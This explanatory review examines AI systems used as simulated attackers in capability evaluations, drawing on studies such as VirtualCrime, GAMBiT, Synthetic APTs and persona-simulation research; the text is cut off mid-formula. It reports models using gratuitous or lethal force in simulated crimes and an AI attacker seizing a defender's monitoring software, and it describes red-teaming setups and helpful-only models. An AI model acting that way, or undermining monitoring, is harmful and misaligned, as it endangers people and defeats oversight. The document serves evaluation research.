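# AI systems as simulated attackers in capability evaluation: how realistic they are and where they mislead

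## What does it mean to use an AI system as a simulated attacker?

Developers of advanced AI models and some governments test whether those models could help someone do serious harm, such as building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. These tests need someone to play the attacker. Human specialists often do this, but evaluators also use AI systems. A simulated attacker is an AI system that an evaluator has instructed or trained to play this role.

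Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report on its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, contains a typical case. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model could run an influence campaign on its own. It could not test this on the public, so it gave the campaign to a helpful-only version of the model, trained to answer all requests so that refusals do not hide capability, and measured how it did against simulated targets. The model scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation, but the company classed the result as inconclusive. The test appeared saturated, with scores too near the maximum to tell one strong model from another. It also had no human targets, so a high score could mean either that the model was persuasive or that the simulated targets were easy to persuade.

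Using human participants would not have removed the difficulty. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls a truly representative sample for uplift trials "probably impossible", expects most studies to use college students, and suggests paying them in a way that emulates a malicious actor's motivation. Money may make a student try harder, but it does not give them a grievance or a fear of arrest. Crime records are also of limited help. *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that fraudsters often conceal what they do and that reports do not always specify which model they used.

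### The vocabulary of threat evaluation

This kind of evaluation starts from a threat model, which describes who might attack, with what resources and aims, and by what route. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, phrase this as a question, "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" Developers answer it, some more carefully than others. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, compared the safety policies of twelve developers. For cyberattacks, the start-up Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million to spend on computing. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

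Red teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses. In automated red teaming, a model carries out the attacks. Ahmad and colleagues also describe mixed approaches, in which people write a first set of attacks and a machine generates more from them.

Capability elicitation means getting a model to perform a task as well as it can, through prompting, tools, training or a larger budget. A model's first answer is a poor guide to its best one. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. An evaluator who stops early leaves an elicitation gap, the difference between what the evaluation got a model to do and what a determined user could get from it. The size of the gap depends on the user because malicious actors, as AISI notes,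 differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can pay for.

Uplift is how much AI access improves a person's performance on a task, compared with doing the same task without it. The comparison is essential because a model may contain a great deal of knowledge and still add little to what a search engine already offers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines human uplift studies as comparing the model with existing tools such as internet search. All these kinds of results can be used in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low in a stated setting.

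### Four jobs

Evaluators ask simulated attackers to do four rather different things, and how much realism matters depends on which.

One use of a simulated attacker is to find failures by probing a model until it does something its developer did not want. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model trained to do this. Anthropic offers a tool called Petri, in which an "auditor" model simulates a setting, holds a long conversation with the model under test and passes the transcript to a judge model for scoring. For this purpose the attacker need not behave like a person, because a failure counts no matter who provokes it. Realism becomes important when the evaluator wants to say how likely people are to find the same failure, or takes a search that finds no failures as a sign of safety.

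When a model imitates a specified adversary, the goal is resemblance. A model that broke into every target by methods the real group has never used would therefore be a bad imitation, even though it would be an excellent red-teamer. Evaluators usually attempt imitation by persona prompting, which means instructing a model to act as a described person or group. In *Synthetic APTs*, for example, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) had a single model play five state-linked hacking groups.

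A wargame is an exercise in which players take the sides of a conflict and respond to one another's moves. When a model plays an opponent, the organisers need it to react believably. If it escalates where a real government would hesitate, the human players learn to handle an opponent that behaves differently from the real one.

The last job stretches the idea of an attacker, since the AI system attacks nothing and only supplies estimates for a risk model, a set of linked quantities such as how many people attempt a crime and how often they succeed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) needed thousands of such values and experimented with having Claude Sonnet 4.5 play a range of experts who estimated how much AI would change each one (the uplift). One human cybersecurity expert then reviewed the uplift values for implausible entries, a check that can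 catch absurd values but is much less likely to catch wrong ones that look plausible.

Evaluators can also do without a simulated attacker. For *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), researchers wrote the criminal's requests, one set for each stage of the crime, and had law enforcement partners and policy officials validate them. This lets people who know real cases choose the requests, but requests written in advance cover only the approaches their writers thought of.

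### What an attacker could do and what an attacker would do

Most capability testing concerns the first of these. When AISI runs models on simulated computer networks, it sets conditions to reflect what a capable human attacker could do, including access to the internet. This is a sensible way to find out whether an attack is possible, but it doesn't show whether anyone would pick that target, accept that risk of arrest, or keep going after a week without progress. Those are questions about attacker cognition, which covers how an attacker chooses goals, targets and methods, judges risk, persists and gives up.

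Even careful threat models tend to neglect the attacker's goals. Zhang proposes that developers describe attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time horizon. Nearly all of these describe means, so two groups with identical scores could want entirely different things.

A model can be a capable simulated attacker and still make the wrong choices about how to attack. *VirtualCrime* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put eight models from 2025 into a text-based world with guards and police, and assigned each a criminal identity and a goal such as theft, kidnapping or a prison break. Each model attempted 40 tasks three times, for a total of 960 runs. Because the researchers assigned the goals, the experiment does not test whether a model would form a malicious intention unprompted, but it does show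 how the models pursued the goals they were given. In 133 runs, about one in seven, the attacker used more force or destruction than its task required, and 26 of those runs reached lethal force or catastrophic damage. Across the eight models, this excess had practically no correlation with how often individual actions succeeded (−0.02).

Tang and colleagues conclude that evaluators should measure capability and propensity separately, citing two models from the same developer. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out single steps about equally well (85.2% and 84.2% without failure), but Haiku went beyond the necessary harm in 18.3% of runs and Sonnet in 5.0%. The two were much less evenly matched over whole runs, where Haiku completed 62% of its crimes and Sonnet only 14%, and this weakens the example. The lack of correlation across all eight models is better evidence, though eight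 is a small number.

The experiment can't show whether a human robber would have been more restrained. Its five human players were AI researchers, graduate students and engineers, included to show that the tasks were feasible, and together they solved 19 of the 40. The prompts also described the situation to the models as a simulation, where nobody gets hurt. Better evidence on the choices humans make has to come from studies designed to observe those choices, such as *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025), in which recruits spent two days trying to infiltrate a mock business network.

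Researchers have little reason to assume that models get such choices right by default. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) notes that earlier work on simulating people with models focused on domains with observable outcomes, immediate feedback or clear objectives. Researchers who study crime often have none of these.

### Four tests of realism

"Realism is an actor-relative property," Zhang writes, and a simulated attacker can only be realistic compared with somebody in particular. Given that somebody, there are four things to compare:

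- Success rate: how often the simulated attacker reaches the goal, against people with the same task and resources.
- Coverage: whether its attacks include the routes that people take.
- Pattern of choices: which goals, targets and methods it picks, and how these shift when the aim or the situation changes.
- Effort and persistence: how many attempts, how much time and how much money it spends before it succeeds or stops.

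An experiment published in October 2026 shows why the success rate alone is not enough. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to label written accounts as truthful or deceptive. Attackers then had up to ten tries to rewrite an account so that the classifier changed its verdict, while keeping the account's meaning. They saw the classifier's response after each try. The human attackers were paid online participants, and the simulated attacker was Llama 3.3, an open-weight model given the same instructions. After exclusions, 223 human and 278 model attempts at the task remained.

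Overall, the classifier was wrong about 52% of the accounts that people had rewritten and 54% of those the model had rewritten. The two kinds of attacker differ more when the results are split by the direction of the attack.

| Attack | Human attackers | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lies that passed as truth | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Truths that passed as lies | 52.2% | 4.2% |
| Average attempts to best result, lies | 4.2 | 2.4 |
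| Average attempts to best result, truths | 4.7 | 3.9 |

People were moderately good at both. The model was superb at one and nearly useless at the other, so on coverage it missed almost half of what the humans could do. The wording of the rewrites suggests why. People adjusted the verbal signs of lying in opposite directions depending on the goal: when they wanted a true story to sound false, they removed sensory and contextual detail and added words about thinking. The model's changes made an account sound more truthful whichever goal it had. On effort, people needed 46% more attempts overall, and those who succeeded wore the classifier's confidence down gradually. (The difference for truths, in the last row, was not statistically significant.)

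The particular figures should not be applied far beyond this study. Llama 3.3 is well behind current models and was given no worked examples, so more elicitation might have improved its performance where it was weak. Pfründer and colleagues tested a single classifier, and they dropped the 70 human rewrites that raters thought least faithful to the original story, but none of the model's. Their participants also had only an hourly wage at stake. The more general lesson is that an aggregate score can hide two opposite errors.

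Persistence is a further problem, because the evaluator usually decides how many attempts the simulated attacker makes. The ten attempts in the experiment, for example, were set by its rules. In capability tests, the evaluator must similarly decide whether to count a task as solved if the model succeeds once in five tries or once in a hundred. Zhang observes that the right number depends on how much time and money the attacker has. A policy that describes the attacker only as "well-resourced" gives the evaluator no way to choose that number.

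### Errors in both directions

Results from a simulated attacker with limited tools can reasonably serve as a lower bound on what a real attacker could do, but not on how harmful its choices would be. Tang and colleagues call their findings a conservative bound because they gave the models no external tools and no task-specific scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act in steps). But a better-equipped attacker might find less need for violence, and a plan that works in a text-based world might fail in a real building.

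A simulated attack can overstate the real threat for several reasons. The target may be easier than the real one, and tests against simulated people, including Anthropic's, do not rule this out. Pfründer and colleagues measured this effect by asking Llama 3.3 to paraphrase the false accounts without mentioning deception. The classifier accepted 35.4% of the paraphrases as true, compared with 53.8% on the first attempt of a deliberate attack, so a good part of the apparent skill was the classifier's weakness to any rewriting. The attacker may also have advantages that a human lacks. A helpful-only model never refuses, whereas a member of the public has to get past the safeguards first, and a simulated criminal does not risk prison. Finally, the simulation begins after the decision to attack, so an evaluator who treats a 90% success rate as a forecast of harm, without asking how many people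 would try, will overestimate the harm.

An evaluation can understate a threat when elicitation is limited, the model refuses, or attack routes are missing. The same evaluation can overstate another threat without the two errors cancelling out. Someone who relied on Llama 3.3 to plan the defence of a lie detector would guard heavily against liars who pass as honest but pay little attention to honest statements altered to look false, which people managed about half the time.

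McCaslin and colleagues argue that outsiders need good evaluation reports to avoid being too cautious or not cautious enough. Both mistakes do harm. As a precaution against the cyber capabilities of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic accepts that its safeguards will block some harmless requests, and an inflated threat estimate would lead it to block more of them for no benefit. But the company can loosen the safeguards later if they prove too strict, whereas a developer that underestimates the threat and publishes a model's weights cannot take them back.

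## How do human attackers decide, and do models decide the same way?

The most detailed record of how human attackers make decisions comes from GAMBiT, the two-day exercise on a mock business network. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, funded the project to find out whether defenders can exploit attackers' habits of thinking. If people make predictable mistakes under pressure, a defender could arrange a network to cause more of them.

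### Two days in a mock company

In *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025), each attacker worked alone on a private copy of a network of about 40 machines, with simulated staff browsing and sending email in the background. Attackers were told to get in, spread, find valuable data and take it out, and they received new objectives every four hours. Before starting, they filled in questionnaires that measured their appetite for risk, their tendency to reflect before answering, and how far the wording of a choice swayed them. During the attack they kept notes and reported every hour on what they had tried and, in the later rounds, why. Software recorded their keystrokes and network traffic.

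The project ran three rounds between July 2024 and March 2025, which 19, 20 and 22 people completed, respectively. All had passed a skills test. In the first and third rounds, the researchers planted traps, which they call triggers, each targeting a bias that psychologists know from other settings. The second round had no traps and served as a control. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* gives figures for the five traps that attackers encountered most often.

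| Trap | Bias it targeted | Met it | Took the bait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password-protected decoy file | Sunk cost: carrying on because of effort already spent | 18 | 10 |
| Altered command that closed the attacker's session | Confirmation bias (discounting evidence against one's belief) and sunk cost | 14 | 8 |
| Ordinary accounts with administrator-style names | Base-rate neglect: trusting a cue and ignoring how often it is right | 13 | 9 |
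| Note offering a quick but risky way in | Loss aversion: weighing a loss more heavily than an equal gain | 17 | 12 |
| Files with eye-catching names | Availability: favouring whatever comes easily to mind | 10 | 6 |

Overall, the traps worked. In the control round, attackers aimed 67.8% of their commands at the 13 machines on the only valid route to the data, compared with 49.5% in the third round. The control group also got further into the network, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.0495), and most participants never got past the second of twelve stages. Intrusion alarms on one important machine went off more often when traps were present.

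It is less clear that the traps worked because of the biases. A perfectly rational attacker would also waste time on a convincing decoy, since nobody can know in advance that it is one. Trying a password left lying around may be worth the risk. The researchers concede that it is rational to target accounts with "admin" in the name, because real administrator accounts often have such names. Tests of particular biases mostly found little effect. People who encountered the misleading accounts interacted with administrator accounts no more than others did and took no longer to gain higher privileges. The altered command did not produce the repeated login attempts that its designers expected. The note with the risky shortcut had the clearest effect, drawing a larger share of activity to the machine where it was stored.

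Beltz and colleagues cite other evidence that experts have these biases. In a study of 111 cyber experts, run under the same IARPA programme, 81% of the biases known from the general literature also appeared in security tasks. GAMBiT found that an environment can divert skilled people over two long days, but did not establish which bias, if any, diverted them.

### What would a loss-averse attacker do?

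GAMBiT's researchers have made three different assumptions about how a loss-averse attacker behaves. They designed the trap for an attacker who hurries because the slow, safe route feels like lost time. For the project's software that infers biases from network activity, they assumed that the attacker will be cautious and prefer actions with little risk of discovery. In *Quantifying Loss Aversion in Cyber Adversaries via LLM Analysis*, Hans, Gurney and colleagues (2025) assume that the attacker will set up more ways of keeping access to a machine once inside. The last two assumptions conflict directly, because the software treats setting up lasting access as raising the risk of discovery.

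Hans and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, split the attackers' notes into separate actions and label those meant to preserve access. Each person had between 6 and 27 labeled actions, with an average of about 14. People with less appetite for risk tended to have more. Risk appetite was the only significant predictor of the four in a regression (p = 0.045), and the regression as a whole was not significant (p = 0.133). Two questionnaire scores for resistance to framing, which is arguably closer to loss aversion than general risk appetite, did not predict the count. The paper reports a sample of 17 people, but its statistics imply 19. These results suggest that cautious attackers may do more to protect their access, but calling the pattern "loss aversion" overstates the evidence.

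A later analysis also casts doubt on the counts. *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (Kim, Carney and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar model-based method to network alerts instead of notes, for 33 attackers from the second and third rounds, and found signs of lasting access for one of them. Either method could be at fault, because network sensors can miss what happens inside a machine, and a model reading notes may label actions the writer only considered. An evaluator comparing a simulated attacker with these people would get very different benchmarks from the two methods.

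Kim and colleagues' main result is that attackers who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking spent less effort surveying the network and more on moving between machines inside it. A score one standard deviation higher went with 2.3 times as much movement relative to surveying. Neither the attackers' division (expert or open) nor the presence of traps predicted which techniques they used. These results are probably less certain than they appear, because the counts varied much more than the statistical model allows for (a dispersion ratio of 3.64, where 1 is expected). If the pattern holds up, there is no single "skilled human attacker" for a model to imitate, and a simulation that behaves much the same way on every run will miss the variety even if it gets the average right.

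Outside GAMBiT, *A Human Study of Cognitive Biases in Web Application Security* (Yang, Grandel and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 university students with some hacking experience. One task hid eight weaknesses in a single web application. Many students showed what radiologists call satisfaction of search, where finding one abnormality makes people less likely to find the next, and these students found 25% fewer targets on average than the rest. The other task tested loss aversion. After each success, students could stop and keep their winnings or continue and risk losing everything, with warnings that their attack might be detected. Loss aversion had no significant effect on whether they continued. Here, too, the evidence that human attackers give up early is stronger than the evidence that they fear loss.

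All these people attacked with permission. Yang and colleagues' students believed their pay depended on their performance, though everyone got $50.

The GAMBiT experiments had no model participants, so they can't show whether a model would fall for the same traps. *Optional Traps* (2026) studies whether attacking models in a laboratory take decoys when they could exploit a real weakness instead. It cites earlier arguments that models may be especially easy to deceive because they read and act on whatever text the environment returns. If that is right, a model and a person could take the same decoy for different reasons, and a defence tuned on one might fail against the other. The study's research questions don't test this difference, because they compare defences with and without deception rather than models with people.

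### How many steps ahead?

Most direct comparisons of how people and models make decisions come from games and surveys with members of the public, so they apply to attackers only by analogy. Games are the closer analogy because attacking a defended system involves guessing what someone else will do.

Economists often describe such guessing with level-k reasoning, where k is the number of rounds of reasoning a player does about what the others will think. The standard illustration is a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. Level-0 players don't think about the others, and their picks average 50. A level-1 player expects this and picks two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player expects level-1 opponents and picks 22.2, and a level-3 player picks 14.8. A level-k player picks 50 × (2/3)^k, which approaches zero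 as k grows. Zero is what players would pick if everyone were perfectly rational and knew that everyone else was too.

In the original experiment, people's guesses averaged 36.7. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites an experiment by Alekseenko and colleagues in which leading models guessed around 18, between levels 2 and 3. The models reasoned further than the people had, but against those people they would lose to a player who guessed 24, because two-thirds of 36.7 is about 24.5.

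Teo, an independent researcher, ran his own tests on Qwen 2.5, a family of small open models from 2024. Human guesses spread over several levels, but each model settled on one or two numbers. The largest answered 44.4 (two-thirds of two-thirds of 100) almost every time, even when the randomness of its output was raised. In a second game, four players repeatedly decided how many of 20 tokens to put into a shared pot. Each token paid 0.4 back to every player, so contributing benefited the group but left the contributor worse off. People typically start by contributing about half their tokens, then give less as they see others holding back. In the data Teo used, their contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. The models' contributions stayed level or rose on average, at every size. The models also didn't cut their contributions in the last round, which had been announced in advance, although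 Teo notes that leading models do so in another benchmark. A simulated attacker that responded as little to other players would keep to its opening strategy even when the defender's behaviour gave it reason to change.

The finding about fixed strategies probably does not extend to stronger models. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 411 people with four models at rock-paper-scissors. Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 programmed opponents with exploitable patterns. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people, mainly because they detected the patterns sooner. The smaller GPT OSS 120B got worse as the game went on.

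Wang and colleagues then used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model writes and improves programs, to find short programs that predicted each player's moves. The program for humans kept a simple tally of the opponent's past moves. The one for Gemini 2.5 Pro tracked what the opponent tended to play after each previous move, and the one for GPT 5.1 kept a larger table still. None of the programs reasoned about what the opponent thought of them, so in level-k terms people and models were all at level 1. The stronger models were better at noticing patterns without taking any more steps of reasoning about the other player's mind. (The programs are hypotheses that fit the data, and need not describe what goes on inside a person or a model.)

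These models were the most advanced at the time. Newer ones have since overtaken them but are unlikely to behave more like people. Wang and colleagues note that in a similar, shorter game, GPT-3.5 played no better than chance and GPT-4 did worse than people. Models have since gone from below human play to above it, so any match with human performance was temporary. An evaluator who upgrades a simulated attacker to the latest model gets a stronger opponent but possibly a poorer imitation of a human one. However, Wang and colleagues did not test expert players, and a skilled intruder may play more like the models than the average participant did.

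*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) offers bounded rationality as an explanation for the gap. People cannot work out the ideal move in most games, so they use shortcuts, and their choices equal the rational answer plus a structured error. A model has seen the textbook solution in training and can retrieve it without the limits that cause the human error. This theory fits the number-guessing game well, but it fits some other comparisons that Teo collects less well. In one, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and people in 37%. The textbook answer is never to cooperate, so the model was further from it than people were. Teo's Qwen experiments suggest that instruction training also has an influence, since models with that training opened more generously than versions without it. In a simulated attacker, retrieving textbook solutions pushes behaviour towards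 cold calculation and instruction training pushes it towards niceness, and neither reliably produces human behaviour.

### Simulated participants against real ones

Researchers who test customer-service software often have a model play the customer. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) checked this practice with real people in *Lost in Simulation*, recruiting about 40 for most combinations of age group and dialect or country. Participants asked a GPT-4o shopping assistant to complete retail tasks that a simulated customer had already tried. For US participants, the assistant's success rate differed from the simulated result by 15.1 percentage points on average across levels of difficulty. The assistant succeeded 30.8% of the time with people on tasks where it had always failed with the simulated customer. It succeeded 39% of the time with people on tasks where its simulated success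 rate was 60%.

Some of the improvement on the hardest tasks was to be expected, because the researchers picked tasks that had failed in five simulated runs, and a sixth might have gone better with any customer. That selection can't explain why the error was larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7). Measured success also depended on which model simulated the customer, rising from 67.0% to 75.9% for the same assistant when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 3.7.

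In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics, on a five-point scale, before and after reading three Reddit comments. Six models then predicted each person's final answer from a profile of that person. The average error ranged from 0.64 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.90 for Llama 3.3, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.68 and GPT-5.2 at 0.73. The models' predicted views shifted more often than people's did, but by less, and most models gave too many neutral answers. The models' rankings of which comments were convincing had almost no correlation with people's rankings.

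How well the models did depended heavily on what the profile contained. When it included the person's real starting view, five of the six showed no systematic lean in either direction. When the models had to guess the starting view from demographics and personality, all six failed. Removing the demographic and personality details made no consistent difference. Real starting views helped partly because people often kept the opinion they began with. Still, the results suggest that knowing a person's prior beliefs helps a model more than a description of the person does. Telling a model that it is a cautious thief resembles giving it personality details (the next section covers the evidence on attacker personas). A record of what a particular thief believed about the target beforehand would be closer to a real starting view, but evaluators rarely have one.

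Better conditioning has narrowed other gaps. Teo pooled models with different settings and framings, which raised the spread of their answers from 0.109 to 0.179, compared with 0.200 for people. Park and colleagues gave each model a long interview with one of 1,000 people. The models predicted those people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Models and people have also matched at the group level in some studies. In Wang and colleagues' study, more complex opponents were harder for both humans and models to beat. One large comparison that Teo lists found GPT models "statistically indistinguishable from a random human" on average across several games.

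### Why a plausible simulation can still be wrong

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) argues that evidence of this kind cannot justify treating simulated people as interchangeable with real ones. The paper reviews how researchers defend such simulations. Some show that readers can't tell simulated answers from human ones, some that experts find the answers sensible, and some that the model gives good reasons for its choices. These results show that the output is plausible, but a model's stated reasons may leave out what drove its answer, and an answer can sound human without being the one humans would give.

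A simulation that matches existing human data can still be wrong about a new experiment. The model may have read about the earlier experiment during training, in which case the match is weak evidence that it can predict a new one. Small errors can also seriously bias a result if they vary with the factor being studied. Suppose that 40% of human attackers give up whether or not they see a warning. A simulation that predicts 45% with the warning and 35% without it is right on average and never off by more than five points, but it wrongly shows the warning raising the share who give up by ten percentage points. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model's labels were 90% accurate but an estimate based on them was off by roughly 30%.

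In a comparison covering 156 published experiments in psychology and management, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects that the original studies had found in people. They also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. If a similar pattern holds for attackers, a simulated trial of a GAMBiT trap would probably show an effect if the trap works, but might well show one even if it doesn't.

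Hullman and colleagues consider simulations useful for exploratory work, such as choosing which experiment to run. For firm conclusions they recommend statistical calibration, in which researchers collect human answers to some of the same tasks, measure the model's error, and use it to correct the larger set of simulated answers. In the warning example, a human sample would reveal the two five-point errors and remove the false effect. But the method needs people from the population being studied. GAMBiT's records could help correct a simulation of hired professionals attacking a practice network, but the corrected simulation would still reflect any differences between those professionals and criminals.

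## Can a model faithfully play a particular attacker?

Persona prompting should work best for state-linked hacking groups, because security companies publish detailed reports on their attacks. MITRE, a US non-profit, summarises many of those reports in ATT&CK, a public catalogue that lists the techniques each group has used. An evaluator can turn a group's entry into a prompt, let the model attack a practice network, and count how many of its actions match the list.

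### Five hacking groups, one model

Balassone and colleagues used this procedure in *Synthetic APTs*, published in June 2026. Two of their five groups, APT28 and APT44 (better known as Sandworm), are units of Russian military intelligence, and a third, APT29, belongs to Russia's foreign intelligence service. APT41 is a Chinese group that combines espionage with crime for profit. Lazarus works for North Korea and steals cryptocurrency as well as secrets. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, played all five. Each persona prompt was several pages long and covered the group's history, aims, temperament and characteristic techniques.

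The personas attacked two simulated networks. One represented a technology company with about 20 machines. The other, which the researchers call the military network, linked a healthcare provider and a government agency and had strict barriers between its parts. An AI defender, either Opus 4.6 or a much smaller model, had 30 minutes to prepare, and the attacker then had about five and a half hours. Each of the five personas faced both defenders on both networks, for a total of 20 runs.

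The choice of persona had no visible effect on who won. The attacker took over between 2 and 12 machines in every run on the company network. On the military network it took none in nine of the ten runs, and in the tenth it took two after the defender's session had ended. The networks' layout is a better explanation. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2026) tested an AI attacker on the same two networks with no defender, and it needed about 4 hours for the company network and 48 for the military one.

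### Precision and coverage

Balassone and colleagues used two measures to judge how well the model imitated each group. Precision is the share of techniques observed in the simulation that the real group is known to use. Coverage (which they call recall) is the share of the group's known techniques that appeared in the simulation.

On the company network, the APT29 persona used 41 techniques, 33 of which are in the catalogue's entry for the real APT29, so its precision was about 80%. Precision doesn't reflect techniques the real group uses that the model left out. If APT29 were known for 100 techniques that could work on that network, the same 33 matches would give a coverage of 33%. In one run on the military network, the APT28 persona used three techniques, all of which the researchers expected from every group. If these count as matches, its precision would be 100% even though its coverage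 would be very low.

| Persona (company network) | Techniques observed | Known for the real group | Precision | Time until Opus 4.6 noticed | Time until the smaller defender noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 | 41 | 33 | 80% | 2 hours | 35 min |
| APT28 | 45 | 32 | 71% | 30 min | 8 min |
| APT41 | 42 | 27 | 64% | 21 min | never |
| APT44 | 42 | 25 | 60% | 49 min | 2 hours |
| Lazarus | 38 | 21 | 55% | never | never |

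The paper's discussion reports coverage of 4% to 34% of the techniques that could have worked on these networks. Coverage is higher in the appendix, which combines all four runs of each persona and ticks roughly half of the techniques it lists. Either way, low coverage is only weak evidence of bad imitation. The catalogue lists techniques a group has used over many years, and the real APT29 would not use most of them in one afternoon either. Coverage also depended on progress, since an attacker stuck at the edge of a network has no chance to use the techniques that come later.

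The behaviour missing from all the personas is more telling. Balassone and colleagues name four kinds: tricking staff to get in, using custom malware, encrypting communications, and removing traces. Their records contain exceptions, all for the APT29 persona, which sent deceptive emails in one run, without result, and used an encrypted channel, according to the appendix. But the real groups are known for much of this behaviour, and the prompts described a good deal of it.

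### Convincing or generic?

Balassone and colleagues interpret these results in two ways. In the abstract, they stress that the personas were faithful enough to be "plausibly mistaken for the real groups". In the discussion, they write that the personas behaved little like their assigned groups and that analysts could not tell them apart because the imitation is "too generic". The first reading relies on precision, and the second mainly on coverage and the similarity between personas.

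The precision figures are weaker evidence than they look because the researchers wrote each persona prompt from the same catalogue entry that they later used for scoring. A match may only show that the model followed instructions. They also had no run without a persona, so the effect of the prompt is unknown. Opus 4.6 matched 80% of APT29's list with the persona, which would be a gain of ten points if it would have matched 70% without one, or fifty points if it would have matched 30%.

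A high match rate might be easy to get because hacking groups share many techniques. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero, 2025) found that only 52 of the 152 groups in ATT&CK (34%) had even one technique that no other group used. The most common technique appeared in the entries of 79 groups. A match with APT29's list therefore shows that an attack could be the work of APT29, not that it probably is. Software is more distinctive. In ATT&CK, 73% of groups used some software that no other group used, although the share fell to 24% in a larger database. The personas lacked purpose-built software.

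Shared techniques don't explain all the scores, however. Lazarus had the most techniques listed (92) in the version of ATT&CK that Saha and colleagues used, so its persona should have matched by chance most often. Yet it had the lowest precision of the five.

The personas also behaved much like one another. According to Balassone and colleagues, all 20 runs began with network scanning and password guessing. In eight of the ten runs on the company network, the attacker took over the defender's monitoring software, which none of the five prompts had suggested. The researchers report some differences at later stages and name a characteristic technique for three of the personas, but their tables list each of those techniques under at least one other persona.

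Some of this convergence came from the design of the experiment. All five personas shared a base prompt that set out the stages of an attack and ranked the types of methods to try, and on each network they had the same objective and time limit. The APT44 prompt described the most destructive hacking group in history, but the model was told to spread through the network, and the appendix lists destroying data as something it never did. The APT29 prompt described operations that last for months or years, but the model had only an afternoon to work.

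Detection times are a rough test of whether the personas changed how the model behaved as well as which techniques it used. The prompts described APT29 as extremely stealthy and APT28 as aggressive. On the company network, both defenders took about four times as long to notice APT29 as APT28, as expected. On the military network the order reversed, with Opus 4.6 noticing APT29 after 35 minutes and APT28 after 90. Lazarus, whose prompt emphasized stealth less than APT29's, went unnoticed in both of its runs on the company network. Single runs vary too much to be conclusive, but these give little sign that the model adopted a group's attitude to risk.

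On balance, "generic" describes the results better than "plausibly mistaken". Whether the personas would fool an experienced analyst is unknown, because the researchers didn't ask one. The researchers also claim that individuals can now operate like a state-backed group, which goes further than their results. The attacker succeeded on a network with default passwords but got almost nowhere on the better-protected one.

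The experiment used one attacking model and one main scaffold. In a preliminary check with a different scaffold and network, two of the five personas (APT28 and APT29) again scored between 55% and 80%. A stronger model might have got further into the military network and had more opportunity to show differences between the groups. Opus 4.6 itself identified which techniques appeared, in reports it drafted from the logs for a human to check. Most of the team works for Alias Robotics, which develops the scaffold and the smaller defending model. The company benefits if its agents seem able to pass for state hackers, so its researchers' admission that the behaviour is generic deserves more weight than their claims of fidelity.

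A persona may also fail to hide the system that is playing it. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that require an intruder to complete revealing tasks, such as writing a short explanation before receiving a password. From the traces left on these services, they picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time and, in a separate experiment, the right scaffold out of four 92% of the time. Part of this success came from agents that named their model when a service asked. When the researchers instructed six models to give a false name, the names became unreliable, but the agents' writing still helped to identify the models. They did not test personas of hacking groups. If the result extends to those, an evaluator who has one model play five groups may be testing a defence against only one attacker.

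### Why villains come out badly

The hacking personas had little room to differ, so their similarity doesn't show what a model can do with a role when it has more freedom. Fiction tests this more cleanly, because no tools or network constrain the model. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) took 800 characters from published stories and sorted them into four moral levels of 200 each: moral paragons such as Jean Valjean, flawed but good people, egoists, and villains such as Joffrey Baratheon. A model received a character's profile and the start of a scene, then continued the scene in character.

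Another model then searched the result for inconsistencies with the profile and rated the severity of each from 1 to 5. The score is

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T

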